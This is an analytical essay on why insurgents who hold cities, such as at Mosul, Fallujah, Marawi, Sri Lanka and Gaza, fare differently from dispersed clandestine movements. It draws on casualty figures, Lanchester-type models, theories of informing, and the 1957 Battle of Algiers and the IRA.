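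The Islamic State defended Mosul more actively. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Defeat by Annihilation*, an article on the 97-day battle for the eastern half, judges that the city was probably too big to defend along its edge. The defenders counter-attacked inside it instead, and sent 482 car bombs at the attackers over the whole battle, some of them guided by drones. In December 2016 an Iraqi armoured column drove through to the Tigris without infantry to protect it and suffered more than a hundred casualties. The government then stopped using tanks in the city, which Spencer and Geroux think delayed victory. A coalition general told Defense One that many streets in the Old City were too narrow for vehicles anyway.

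Finally, the army has to hold what it has cleared. At Fallujah, an American armoured task force advanced faster than the Marines next to it. Insurgents slipped through the gap and attacked the task force from behind, so it had to turn round and clear the same streets again. The coalition controlled most of the city after nine days but searched it for five more weeks, then let residents back through five screening points. In Mosul, experienced troops handed each neighbourhood over to police and less experienced units before moving on to the next.

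### Four defeats compared

Most of the figures below come from the Modern War Institute's case studies and from Pinney. The table gives a range where other counts differ.

| | Fallujah | Mosul | Marawi | Tamil Tigers' last territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 7 November to 23 December 2004 | 16 October 2016 to 9 July 2017 | 23 May to 23 October 2017 | Late 2008 to 19 May 2009 |
| Defenders | About 3,000 | 3,000 to 12,000 | 900 to 1,000 | No agreed count |
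| Attackers | About 15,500 | Over 100,000 | About 12,000 by the end | An army enlarged by 80,000 recruits |
| Days of fighting | 46 | 266 | 153 | 137 after the capital fell |
| Defenders killed | 1,000 to 2,000 | Thousands | About 920 | 22,000 in 2006–09, by the army's count |
| Attackers killed | 50 to 107 | Disputed; up to 8,200 | 165 | 6,261 in 2006–09, by the government's count |
| Civilians killed | 581 to 800 | 9,000 to 11,000 | 47 to 87 | 9,000 (government, all deaths) to 40,000 (UN report) |
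| Damage | Over 60% of buildings damaged, 20% destroyed | About 40,000 buildings damaged or destroyed | Over 95% of buildings in the eastern half damaged | No comparable count |

Some of these figures are uncertain. For Fallujah, Spencer and colleagues count 50 coalition dead, while Wikipedia's *Second Battle of Fallujah* gives 107; the lower figure probably excludes deaths after the main assault. Spencer and Geroux's upper estimate of 8,200 Iraqi dead at Mosul looks too high. General Joseph Votel, who commanded American forces in the region, told Congress in late March 2017 that 774 Iraqi soldiers had died in more than five months of fighting.

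The civilian toll at Mosul is better documented. The Associated Press got a list of 9,606 names from the city's morgue and checked it against several databases. It attributed about a third of the deaths to coalition or Iraqi bombardment and another third to the Islamic State, and could not assign the rest. Iraq's prime minister gave a figure of 1,260, and the coalition accepted responsibility for 326. Reporters could confirm only about 4,200 of the names as civilian, and *Vast Undercount of Mosul Dead*, Truthdig's version of the same investigation, says the others probably include some fighters. The list leaves out people thought to be in mass graves or under the rubble.

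Emptying a city seems to affect the civilian death toll more than how the army fights inside it. At Fallujah, 2 to 3 percent of the people who stayed died. In Marawi, about 2,000 people were trapped in the eastern half, and between 2 and 4 percent of them died. At Mosul, the rate was around 1 percent of the population before the battle, and higher among those who stayed. These are rough estimates, because nobody counted the people who remained and some victims in Marawi died while fleeing. But Mosul's toll was more than ten times Fallujah's mainly because so many more people were there. Leaving also harms civilians. The fighting in Marawi drove more than 400,000 people from their homes, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and 120,000 were still displaced three years later.

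### What a state gave the Sri Lankan army to destroy

The Tamil Tigers began in the 1970s by robbing banks and shooting informers and policemen. By the end of the 1990s, they had captured nearly two-thirds of their heavy weapons and small arms from the Sri Lankan army. Marks writes in *Sri Lanka* that their growing strength forced the government into a ceasefire in February 2002, which left them running a state in practice. According to RSIS (2009), a security institute in Singapore, this state had its capital at Kilinochchi and covered a third of the island until late 2008. The Tigers had a standing army, a navy and a small air arm.

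Each of these gave the government something to attack. A regular army needs far more shells and fuel than a guerrilla band does, and the Tigers brought theirs in by sea. *A Guerrilla War At Sea* (Povlock, 2011) explains that they therefore needed secure shipping routes, and that the Sri Lankan navy, long treated as a support service for the army, eventually took control of the approaches to the island. Between 2006 and 2008 the navy fought 32 actions at sea, in which the Tigers lost 11 floating warehouses carrying over 10,000 tonnes of weapons and munitions. *Taming the Tigers* (Manoharan) describes how the air force bombed the Tigers' bases and fixed defences on land.

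Holding territory also made the Tigers easier to find, because they had to defend a front and the army knew roughly where they would be. General Sarath Fonseka, the army's commander, said the Tigers had come to think of themselves as a conventional army and that "we were like two armies fighting". His troops, meanwhile, had learned to fight like guerrillas. Eight-man teams went deep into the jungle behind the Tigers' lines, ambushed them and called in air strikes on their leaders. Fonseka cared less about holding ground than about keeping up attacks and killing fighters.

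Pinney argues that becoming a regular force helped bring the Tigers down, but he also gives other causes, which make it hard to say how much it contributed. A commander in the east had defected in 2004 with 3,000 trained fighters. Thirty-two countries had banned the Tigers as terrorists, which made it harder to collect money from Tamils abroad, who had been giving about $200 million a year. The army was also far larger than before. Fighting as a regular force had won the Tigers the ceasefire and the state while the army was weak. By the time the army improved, they had too much to defend and no quick way to go back to hiding.

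Kilinochchi fell on 2 January 2009, and on 25 January troops entered Mullaittivu, the last town the Tigers held. The Tigers retreated to a shrinking strip of coast with their leaders and, by a UN panel's later estimate, some 330,000 civilians. The panel found that the army shelled the strip heavily, including areas it had told civilians were safe, and that the Tigers shot people who tried to leave. The navy blocked escape by sea. On 19 May the government announced the death of Velupillai Prabhakaran, the Tigers' founder and leader. The people who could have organised a guerrilla campaign had been on the strip with him, and none followed, although Dawn's *Sri Lanka Tigers set to return to guerrilla warfare* had reported analysts' view that the conflict would go on by other means.

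### Gaza, where the stronghold was underground

Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, had ruled Gaza since 2007. On 7 October 2023 it led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and the attackers took 251 hostages. Hamas had a government, a tax system and brigades with named commanders, as the Tigers did, but unlike them it had put much of its army underground. Israeli officials estimated in January 2024 that 560 to 720 kilometres of tunnels ran beneath the territory, which is about 41 kilometres long.

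Gaza's tunnels were fixed, so in one sense the territory was a huge fortress. But the tunnels also let Hamas fight like a dispersed force. Its fighters could give up a street without leaving the neighbourhood, split into groups of a few men and come back up after the tanks had gone. Losing any single position was not enough to end the fighting.

This upset the usual order of an urban siege. Israel and Egypt controlled the borders, so Gaza was already cut off, but civilians could not leave, and the Israeli army moved them from one part of the territory to another. For much of the war, the army also did not hold the areas it had cleared. It fought through Jabalia, in the north, in late 2023 and returned in May and October 2024. It raided al-Shifa, Gaza's largest hospital, in November 2023 and fought there again for two weeks in March 2024. Each time it returned, it said that Hamas had regrouped.

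The death toll was far higher than in any of the four cases in the table, except perhaps Sri Lanka. By the ceasefire of October 2025, Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had counted more than 67,000 dead. Israel had lost more than 450 soldiers in Gaza since its ground invasion began, and UN satellite analysis found damage to about four-fifths of all buildings. Israeli leaders said nearly 20,000 fighters had been killed by early 2025. But the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. A list of names will miss some of the dead, so the true figure may lie in between.

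Analysts drew opposite conclusions from the same fighting. In June 2024 the political scientist Robert Pape argued in "Hamas Is Winning", an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that a group's strength lies in its ability to recruit and that Israel's offensive was increasing Hamas's. Two months later the magazine ran "Israel Is Winning" by John Spencer, a co-author of the case studies on Fallujah and Mosul. Spencer pointed to the destruction of Hamas's organised units but thought a lasting victory would need a new government in Gaza. Officials were divided too. Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, said in September 2024 that Hamas no longer existed as a military formation and was fighting as guerrillas. In January 2025 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Hamas had recruited almost as many men as it had lost.

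Gallant and Blinken could both be right. Hamas lost its brigades, most of its senior commanders and the ability to repeat the attack of 7 October, but it kept enough armed men to police the streets. When the ceasefire began, Israeli troops pulled back but kept just over half of the territory. In the rest, where most Gazans lived, Hamas's men reappeared within days and killed members of rival clans. Hamas also got nearly 2,000 prisoners and detainees released in exchange for the last living hostages. The American plan behind the ceasefire required Hamas to disarm and give up governing, but at the end of 2025 it had not disarmed. It was badly damaged but still controlled part of Gaza, a better result than the Islamic State got at Mosul. This was partly because the hostages gave Israel a reason to bargain that the Iraqi government never had.

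### What the defenders gained

The defenders of Mosul held out for nearly nine months, although the Iraqi government had expected the battle to last three. But time helps a besieged force only if something may change while it holds out, such as help arriving or the attackers losing their nerve. In April 2004, the insurgents in Fallujah needed to last only until Iraqi politicians intervened. Nobody was coming to relieve Mosul, and according to the Washington Institute's version of the Combating Terrorism Center's article, the defenders had no hope of breaking out as a group once they were encircled.

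The Islamic State's defenders did wear down the attackers. Iraq's best unit, the Counter-Terrorism Service, may have had half its men killed or wounded, because commanders used a force trained for raids as ordinary infantry. The coalition dropped so many guided bombs that the American stockpile ran dangerously low. But Iraq and its allies could replace men and bombs, while the Islamic State was sending child soldiers and civilians into battle by the spring of 2017.

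Publicity was a less certain gain. News of Marawi's fall spread worldwide within hours, but the Philippine army later won much of the contest for public opinion by filming its soldiers rescuing civilians. The fighting in Fallujah did more political damage to the Iraqi government. The main Sunni party left the government in protest, an association of Sunni clerics called for a boycott of the January 2005 election, and few Sunnis voted. Human shields helped the Islamic State very little. An air strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 killed more than a hundred civilians, or more than two hundred by Spencer and Geroux's count. The strike, heavy losses and rain all contributed to a three-week pause, but Iraqi officers told the Associated Press that they soon went back to fighting as before.

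Some fighters got away. Islamic State fighters crossed the Tigris by boat as eastern Mosul fell, but only to the half of the city that the coalition attacked next. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the jihadist leader whom the Americans hoped to find in Fallujah, was not there and fought on until an air strike killed him in 2006. We Are The Mighty's *Second Battle of Fallujah* reports that attacks in and around the city gradually increased again after the battle. At Marawi nearly all the defenders died, including two leaders whom a sniper shot as they ran across a street in the last week. The Islamic State went back into hiding after it lost its cities because it had kept networks outside them, whereas the Tigers had put nearly everything into the territory they lost.

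### The strongholds nobody attacked

All of this evidence comes from places that an army decided to storm. A stronghold that the government leaves alone produces no battle to study, so a list of sieges makes holding a fortified place look more dangerous for insurgents than it is. Idlib, a rebel enclave in north-western Syria, held for years after other rebel cities had fallen.

The objection applies even to the places in the table. The Islamic State ruled Mosul for 28 months before the assault began, because Iraq's government chose to retake Tikrit, Ramadi and Fallujah first. Fallujah's insurgents had six months of quiet after the Americans gave up in the spring. The Tigers captured Kilinochchi in 1998 and held it for more than ten years. Only the fighters in Marawi had no quiet period, because the battle began with a raid on their leaders three days before they had planned to seize the city.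 For most of the time insurgents held these strongholds, they gained money, recruits and a government from them, and in 2005 Kilinochchi would have looked like a success.

Governments also prefer to attack when they expect to win. The attackers outnumbered the defenders by about five to one at Fallujah, twelve to one at Marawi and at least eight to one at Mosul. Armies that could not gather such a force often did not attack, and the table omits those cases. The four defeats are good evidence that insurgents lose a city once a much larger army with artillery and aircraft commits to taking it and accepts the damage. How long they can hold it before then depends on the government's other wars, its money and its allies, which can all change quickly. Sri Lanka's army added nearly 40,000 troops in 2008 alone, and the Tigers' state was gone by the following May.

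## How dispersal protects a weaker force

The armies that retook Fallujah, Mosul and Marawi knew where their enemy was. A dispersed force keeps an army from knowing this. It spreads over more ground than the army can guard, its fighters look like everyone else, and it divides into groups so that capturing one does not necessarily lead the army to another. Each of these protections has limits, and some governments have overcome them.

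### More ground than an army can guard

The best-known estimate of what it takes to guard a whole country comes from the Arab Revolt against Ottoman Turkey, which began in June 1916. T. E. Lawrence, a British liaison officer with the Arabs, recalled in *The Evolution of a Revolt* (1920) that they started with ordinary warfare and did badly. Their attack on the Turkish garrison at Medina failed. They then tried to hold hills on the road to Mecca that Lawrence had judged almost impregnable, but the Turks broke through in 24 hours. In January 1917 the Arabs stopped trying to block the road and marched 200 miles north to a port from which they could raid the railway that supplied Medina. The Turks turned back, put half their force into Medina and spread the other half along the railway.

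That March, ill in a tent, Lawrence worked out how many men the Turks would need if the Arabs never offered battle and instead went "drifting about like a gas". He put the area at perhaps 140,000 square miles and thought the Turks would need a fortified post of at least twenty men for every four square miles. His memoir, *Seven Pillars of Wisdom*, gives the total as 600,000 men.

Lawrence's multiplication is slightly off. An area of 140,000 square miles needs 35,000 posts, and twenty men in each makes 700,000. A few lines later he rounds the area to a hundred thousand square miles, which gives 500,000. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the Ottoman Empire was also fighting the British in Palestine and Mesopotamia and could not have spared even 500,000 men. Even 700,000 men would have come to only five per square mile. The coalition had about 1,600 per square mile when it attacked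 Fallujah in November 2004.

A raid on the railway that spring shows the effect of the shortage of men. Lawrence and a few dozen tribesmen buried a mine under the track between two stations that together held 1,300 Turkish soldiers. Turkish patrols found their footprints the next morning and searched, but missed the mine. A train then ran over it without setting it off. The raiders came back at dusk, reset the mine, blew up a small bridge and cut about 200 rails. They were many miles away when a locomotive bringing new rails set off the mine. The Turks had to protect the whole line every day because the raiders needed only one empty stretch for a few hours. The raiders could travel far to find one, since each man carried six weeks' flour on his camel and could ride fifty miles in an easy day. Lawrence reckoned that a force five times as mobile as the Turks could match them with a fifth of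 their number.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that every four square miles of desert needs a post, as if every part were equally worth guarding. The raiders' camels had to drink about every three days, so an army that held the wells might have managed with far fewer posts. Better surveillance would also reduce the number of men needed, to 70,000 if aircraft let each post watch forty square miles. A government can also change the terrain. In 1901 and 1902 the British divided up the South African countryside with about 8,000 blockhouses joined by wire fences, and the Boer guerrillas eventually surrendered. The British also burned farms and held Boer and African civilians in camps, where tens of thousands died.

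Lawrence never got to test his theory fully, because General Edmund Allenby's British army broke the main Turkish force in Palestine in 1918 and ended the war there. Lawrence admitted that the Arabs had not proved their case. He also listed conditions that few rebels enjoy, including a base safe even from the fear of attack. The Arabs had this in the desert and in ports protected by the Royal Navy, though evidence from other wars on the value of such sanctuaries is mixed. Another condition was a population in which 2 percent fought and 98 percent sympathised enough not to betray them. On an earlier raid, a shepherd boy wandered close to the Arabs' hiding place above a station held by some 400 soldiers. They tied him up, because the size of the desert would not have helped them if he had told the garrison.

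### Fire against an enemy nobody can see

Mathematicians have tried to measure how much a force gains when its enemy does not know where it is. Most start from equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 to describe how two forces wear each other down. *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (Deitchman, 1962) adapted them to an ambush.

In the model, S soldiers face G guerrillas. The guerrillas can see the soldiers and aim at them, so each guerrilla hits soldiers at a steady rate, a, and the state loses a × G soldiers an hour. The soldiers cannot see the guerrillas, so they fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. How often they hit anyone depends on how much they fire and how many guerrillas are there, so the guerrillas lose b × S × G men an hour. The number b is tiny because a hidden man takes up so little of the area. Spreading the same guerrillas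 over twice the area halves b.

Dividing the first loss by the second shows that the state loses a ÷ (b × S) soldiers for every guerrilla it kills. This price rises as the fight goes on, since fewer soldiers are left to fire into the same area. Adding up the losses until both sides have nobody left gives the point at which they are evenly matched:

G = (b ÷ 2a) × S²

Suppose a is 0.01 and b is 0.000002. Then 100 hidden guerrillas match 1,000 soldiers. The state loses five soldiers for each guerrilla at the start, and ten by the time it is down to 500 soldiers. If the soldiers find out where the guerrillas are and can aim at them, also at a rate of 0.01, both sides fight on equal terms. The guerrillas then need 1,000 men to match 1,000 soldiers, ten times as many as when they were hidden, even though their rifles are the same.

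| Soldiers | Hidden guerrillas needed to match them | Located guerrillas needed to match them |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Because the number of soldiers is squared, hiding helps guerrillas most in small fights, which gives them a reason to attack patrols and avoid divisions. In the last row, the guerrillas are packed so densely that blind fire does as much damage over the whole battle as aimed fire would. The state can also take advantage of the effect of size, and Deitchman concluded that regular troops could win by choosing suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes for each encounter.

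The figures for a and b are invented, and nobody could measure them in a real war. The model also assumes that guerrillas stay until they win or die, whereas real ones leave when the fight turns against them. It leaves out new fighters joining either side and civilians living in the area that the soldiers are shelling.

In the model in Kress and Szechtman's *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (2009), a government without good intelligence misses the insurgents and hits bystanders, and some of the people this angers join the insurgency. In a simplified version, every strike kills one person and every two bystanders killed produce one new guerrilla. If 30 strikes in a hundred hit guerrillas, the other 70 produce 35 recruits, and the insurgency grows by five. If 40 hit, it shrinks by ten. When fewer than one strike in three hits a guerrilla, the strikes make the insurgency larger. Kress and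 Szechtman found that even on assumptions that favour the government, it could not wipe out the insurgency by force and could at best hold it at a fixed size.

That result is stronger than the historical record supports, since governments have wiped out some insurgencies, including the Tamil Tigers. By the end, though, the Tigers were no longer hiding in the way the model assumes.

Neither model includes territory. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) divides a country into regions that favour one side or the other, and either side can hold a friendly region or occupy a hostile one. The outcome then depends on how many people favour each side and how well each fights on friendly and hostile ground, not on the starting sizes of the two forces. A government supported by 40 percent of the people wins outright only if the rebels free regions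 that favour them at less than two-thirds of the rate at which the government overruns those regions. Otherwise, it can at best reach a stalemate.

Atkinson and colleagues lacked good enough data to test their model, but they applied it to wars then under way. For Afghanistan, the model implied that the government could keep the Taliban from taking the country by maintaining its support in the areas it already held, without pushing the Taliban out of theirs. Ten years later the Taliban took the whole country. A second version of the model, in which people switch to whichever side seems to be winning, fits that collapse better because no stalemate is stable and one side ends up with everything. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025) studies how different assumptions about collateral damage change the outcome. All these models depend on assumptions about how much the government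 knows or how the population behaves, both of which are hard to observe from outside.

### Who informs on whom

Armies learn where guerrillas are mostly from the people who live near them. Kalyvas argued in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that whether people inform depends more on fear than on which side they prefer. A villager who dislikes the guerrillas will still keep quiet if the army leaves at dusk and the guerrillas come at night. The same villager may talk once soldiers live in the village and can protect informers. The army therefore tends to learn the most where it is already strong and the least where the guerrillas are, which is where it needs the information.

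Kalyvas sorted places into five zones, from full government control to full rebel control. In the first zone the government hears about almost everything, but few rebel helpers remain for people to report. Informers help it most in the second, where it is clearly the stronger side but the rebels still have helpers. In the middle zone, where neither side has the upper hand, he expected few denunciations, because anyone who named a neighbour to the army would have to fear that the neighbour's family would name them to the rebels. The fourth and fifth zones mirror the first two, with people informing the rebels about the government's supporters.

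Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, turned part of this argument into a short game that also shows when guerrillas can keep people quiet. In the game, guerrillas control a village to a degree between 0 and 1, and this number is also their chance of identifying the right person after someone talks to the army. Killing the wrong person costs them support. If they lose four times as much from a successful leak as from a mistaken killing, they do nothing when their control is below 0.2, because they would kill the wrong person too often. If a villager gains as much from informing as he would lose by dying, he informs when their control is 0.5 or lower. Between 0.2 and 0.5, people inform and the guerrillas kill suspects. Above 0.5, nobody informs and the guerrillas don't have to kill anyone. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether people in a quiet village support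 the guerrillas or just expect them to catch informers.

Kikuta and colleagues object that Kalyvas's original theory treats control as something that military strength and geography settle in advance, whereas armed groups often bargain over it, sometimes without ever talking. In the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, government militiamen ruled by day and Communist guerrillas collected taxes at night, and for a time both sides kept to the arrangement because it suited them. So an army may know little about a district partly because it decided the district was not worth a fight. If that is common, the link between control and information is real, but a government could change its control over a district faster than a map of the five zones suggests.

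A group can also control people without controlling the land they live on. *Social Control in Civil Wars* (2023) describes groups that reach people through family ties, taxes and courts in places where they have no standing armed presence. The Taliban taxed Afghans and settled their disputes in this way before 2021, and jihadist groups in Mali turned to less visible forms of rule when the army pressed them. Such a group can learn who has been talking to soldiers even in a town that soldiers patrol, so moving troops in may not make informing safe.

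### Many cells and one channel

A movement can divide itself into cells that know nothing of one another to guard against the kind of total loss that finished the Tamil Tigers. Suppose a movement has ten cells, and the police have a 50 percent chance of discovering each one within a year. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of losing all ten is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1 percent. On average, five cells survive the year.

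The protection wears off unless the survivors recruit. After five years, each original cell has a one in 32 chance of having survived, and the chance that all ten are gone is about 73 percent. A movement that replaces its losses every year starts each year with ten cells, so its chance of losing them all that year stays at 0.1 percent.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose all ten cells get their money through the same courier, and there is a 10 percent chance each year that the police turn him into an informer. The chance of losing everything in a year is now just over 10 percent, about a hundred times higher than before. Adding ten more cells makes almost no difference, because they depend on the courier too. The movement could do without couriers, but then its leaders could not send money or orders, which is one of the drawbacks of secrecy.

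Arrests can also spread from cell to cell without a common courier. Suppose every prisoner can name two members whom the police don't yet know, and some of those named hear of the arrest and move before the police reach them. If the police catch more than half of those named, each arrest leads on average to more than one other, and the arrests can multiply until the police have most of the network. If they catch less than half, the trail dies out. Cells protect a movement by limiting how many names each prisoner knows, but the police can overcome that by acting faster than news of an arrest travels.

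### Algiers, 1957

The National Liberation Front (FLN), which was fighting for Algerian independence, had a bombing network in the Casbah, the crowded old quarter of Algiers. Yacef Saadi led the network, and most of its members knew only a few others. Its bombs killed civilians in cafés and other public places, and the police could not find the bomb makers. In January 1957 the French government gave police powers to General Jacques Massu and sent in his several thousand paratroopers.

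Massu's men first established control and then sought information, in the order Kalyvas's theory would suggest. They closed off the Casbah with checkpoints, counted its residents and numbered its houses. Colonel Roger Trinquier divided the city into sectors, blocks and buildings and made someone in each responsible for its residents, so that a stranger or an absence would quickly stand out. When the FLN called a general strike at the end of January, soldiers forced shops to open and people to go to work.

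The paratroopers arrested large numbers of suspects and tortured many of them for names, often at night, so that they could raid the next address before anyone there knew of the arrest. They used the answers to chart the network and fill in the gaps. In late February they caught Larbi Ben M'hidi, one of the FLN's national leaders, and killed him in custody. The army called his death a suicide, but a French officer, Paul Aussaresses, admitted the killing in 2001. Paul Teitgen, who oversaw the police in Algiers, signed detention orders for about 24,000 people and later counted just over 3,000 of them as missing. Historians dispute his total but agree that the army routinely tortured prisoners and that many died in its custody.

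Bombings fell sharply by the end of March, and most of the paratroopers left the city. Yacef was still free and rebuilt what he could. In June his people put bombs in street lamps and a casino, and the paratroopers came back.

This time the French relied more on informers. Captain Paul-Alain Léger had persuaded or forced captured FLN members to change sides, and he sent them back into the Casbah in workmen's overalls to point out their old comrades. In August the French captured Hacène Guendriche, a senior commander in the network, and turned him too. He kept his post and went on exchanging letters with Yacef while reporting to Léger. Ordinary members knew little about one another, but their commanders still had to write to each other, and the French were now reading the letters. The letters and the arrest of a courier led the French to the house where Yacef was hiding, and he surrendered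 there on 24 September. Two weeks later soldiers surrounded the last important member of the network, Ali la Pointe, and blew up his hiding place, killing him and some of his neighbours.

Léger then exploited the fear of informers itself. He let FLN guerrillas in the mountains east of Algiers find forged evidence of traitors in their ranks, and their commander, Amirouche, had hundreds of his own people killed, or thousands by some estimates.

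The methods that worked in Algiers were hard to extend to a whole country. They had required a division of elite troops in one city, where the army could seal in and count the population, and the network had begun to recover when most of those troops left. Other parts of the FLN also did not depend on Yacef. Its other national leaders had fled Algiers after Ben M'hidi's arrest and regrouped in Tunis, and its rural guerrillas had their own commanders. In December 1960 crowds carried FLN flags through Algiers, and France accepted Algerian independence in 1962.

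## What long-lived dispersed movements gave up and what they gained

Yacef Saadi's bombers in Algiers could blow up cafés but could never have held territory. Some other hidden movements lasted for decades under the same limits. Secrecy left them with fewer recruits, less money, fewer weapons and less control over their own members, and most of their gains were concessions that a government chose to make.

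### Taking and hurting

In 1966 the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished military power, which lets you take what you want, from the power to hurt, which lets you make someone give it to you. *Terrorism and Territory* (Sánchez-Cuenca 2009) applies this distinction to insurgents. Guerrillas who hold territory have some of both, since they can overrun a police post and keep it. A group without territory lives among the enemy's police and cannot train a battalion or wear uniform, so it has little except the power to hurt. Sánchez-Cuenca calls such groups terrorist because they lack territory, whoever their victims are. About 60 percent of the people killed by the IRA, and 65 percent of those killed by ETA, which fought for Basque independence from Spain, were soldiers, police or other combatants.

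A hidden group can therefore win only what its enemy agrees to hand over. Suppose a government expects a bombing campaign to cost it H if it continues. A concession would cost it V, and there is a chance p that the bombs will really stop once it concedes. Conceding pays only if

p × H > V

If H is 100 and p is 0.8, the government should be willing to give up anything whose loss it counts as less than 80. Releasing prisoners early might be a loss of 20, sharing regional office a loss of 60, and handing over the whole state a loss of thousands, far more than the harm from the bombs. These numbers are invented, and real governments also worry that conceding to one group will encourage others, which raises V. Still, the comparison may help explain why hidden groups have sometimes won concessions but hardly ever control of a country.

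H is small for most hidden groups. Among those that killed anyone in Western Europe between 1965 and 2005, the median group killed three people, and only the IRA killed more than a thousand. The median civil war killed about 10,500 people, though Sánchez-Cuenca warns that the two figures are not strictly comparable.

### Few members, little money and light weapons

Sánchez-Cuenca puts the IRA at about 900 active members, Italy's Red Brigades at about 425 and ETA at no more than 500. The FARC had about 18,000 fighters, and even a low estimate for the Tamil Tigers is 3,000. A group that holds territory can recruit in the open, while one that hides has to approach people its members already know. O'Connor (2023), in *Clandestinity and insurgent consolidation*, notes that a hidden group struggles to grow once it has used up those contacts.

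If each recruit has a 2 percent chance of being an informer, a group that takes on 20 people has a 67 percent chance of letting in no informers. With 100 recruits the chance falls to 13 percent, and with 500 it is practically zero. Two South American groups grew large in the cities without holding territory. The Montoneros in Argentina had about 3,500 members at their peak, and Uruguay had some 4,000 Tupamaros in prison by 1973. Both groups ceased to be serious fighting forces within a decade of their founding.

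Hidden groups are usually poor as well. In 2002 a British parliamentary committee put the IRA's income at £5 million to £8 million a year, much of it from smuggling and other crime. Estimates of the Islamic State's income in 2014, when it could tax cities and sell oil, range from about $1 billion to nearly $2 billion. After the group lost its territory, UN monitors put its reserves in the tens of millions. Groups that can't collect taxes rob, kidnap and extort instead, which gives their victims a reason to go to the police.

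Territory also affects how a group fights. *How Armed Groups Fight* (de la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca 2015) compared 122 armed groups active between 1970 and 1997 and found that groups without territory relied mainly on bombs. Groups that held territory made more attacks in which a large team stormed and occupied a place. The pattern largely held within groups too. Guerrillas with territory elsewhere fought more like groups that had none when they were in the biggest cities, where they had to hide.

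A dispersed movement that gets heavy weapons still has trouble using them. In the mid-1980s Libya shipped the IRA more than a hundred tonnes of arms, including heavy machine guns and surface-to-air missiles. The IRA had few places where it could train with such weapons or use them without losing them. The most useful part of the cargo was Semtex, a plastic explosive that one person can carry in a bag.

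Hiding may not have caused all of this weakness, since, as Kalyvas argued, weak groups are the ones that go underground. De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca point out that rebels soon learn whether the army can push them out, and that most give up on territory if it can. Their earlier study, *Rebels without a Territory* (2012), found that insurgencies with territory were more common in poor countries, while those without it tended to occur in middle-income countries, where governments can usually police more of the country. Even the comparison between cities and countryside does not settle how much of the weakness hiding caused, since the state is usually stronger in the cities.

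The IRA did try to hold ground in the early 1970s, when it kept the police and army out of parts of Belfast and Derry. In July 1972 the British sent in thousands of troops, who met very little resistance, and the IRA went back to fighting in secret.

### The terrorist's dilemma

In *The terrorist's dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that the tools leaders use to control their members also expose the group to the government. The leader of a hidden group has to give money, weapons and targets to people who may steal, slack off or kill the wrong victims, and secrecy makes this easier to conceal. The leader can demand receipts and reports, but the police may find them. Marone (2014), reviewing the book, explains that groups give up some security either to spend their money efficiently or to control whom their members attack. The choice is harder when members and leaders want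 different things, when the violence has to be precise, when members cannot tell which attacks will help, and when police pressure is heavy.

Some of the records concern petty matters. In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, wrote to an explosives expert about travel money. The expert had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the rest. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) quotes the letter from files that American forces captured.

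Shapiro and Siegel give several reasons for keeping papers like these. An attack may fail through bad luck or because the person responsible did not try, and a leader needs a record of many attacks to tell the difference. A small group cannot easily replace a poor member, so it needs punishments short of expulsion, and these depend on remembering who did what. Leaders also die or go to prison, and the group then loses whatever they have not written down.

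ETA continued to keep written records even after police had used them against it. In November 1986 French police found a large store of its documents in the Sokoa chair factory, and the French and Spanish police used them to carry out a series of damaging raids. The following year the French captured one of ETA's top leaders, who was carrying a chart of the organisation.

Shapiro and Siegel also read 90 memoirs by members of armed groups. Fifty-seven described serious conflicts between what leaders wanted and what members did, and 65 described three or more levels of command. Only 25 mentioned record-keeping or other monitoring that put the group at risk. Shapiro and Siegel think this number is low because memoirists leave out dull paperwork. That is plausible, but we still don't know how common the practice was.

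Messages are as dangerous as records, but avoiding them makes a movement harder to run. Osama bin Laden spent his last years in a walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, with no telephone or internet connection. He sent letters by courier on memory sticks, and replies could take weeks or months. In the letters he complained that allied groups were killing Muslim civilians and ruining al-Qaeda's reputation, but he could not make them stop. The CIA found the house by tracing his courier, and American commandos killed him there in May 2011. Al-Qaeda had managed much better before 2001, when the Taliban gave it a sanctuary in Afghanistan. Shapiro calls that period "the exception that proves the rule", according to Social Science Space (2015).

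The IRA seems to be another exception. When it moved to cells in the late 1970s, it also set up an internal security squad and trained members to resist interrogation. Shapiro accepts that these changes made the group more secure and efficient without much loss of control, and attributes this to new organisational methods that few groups adopt. Marone wonders whether the trade-offs are less rigid than Shapiro thinks.

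But the IRA's success was less complete than it looked. Its internal security squad questioned suspected informers and investigated failed operations, so its members learned more about the organisation than almost anyone else in it. The British army had recruited one of the squad's leading members, code-named Stakeknife, as an agent, which is what Shapiro's argument would predict.

### Reaching people without ruling them

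A hidden movement has no population of its own to govern, so it cannot easily show people what its rule would be like, but it can still do some of the work of a government. O'Connor studied the M-19, a Colombian group that fought mostly in cities from 1974 to 1990. He argues that research on rebel government wrongly leaves out groups without territory, although most insurgent movements never get any. Such a group can settle disputes, punish thieves, or provide an armed guard for an electrician who is connecting houses to the grid without permission. Each favour brings the group into contact with people outside its own circle. The IRA similarly policed Catholic districts, beating petty criminals or shooting them in the knees.

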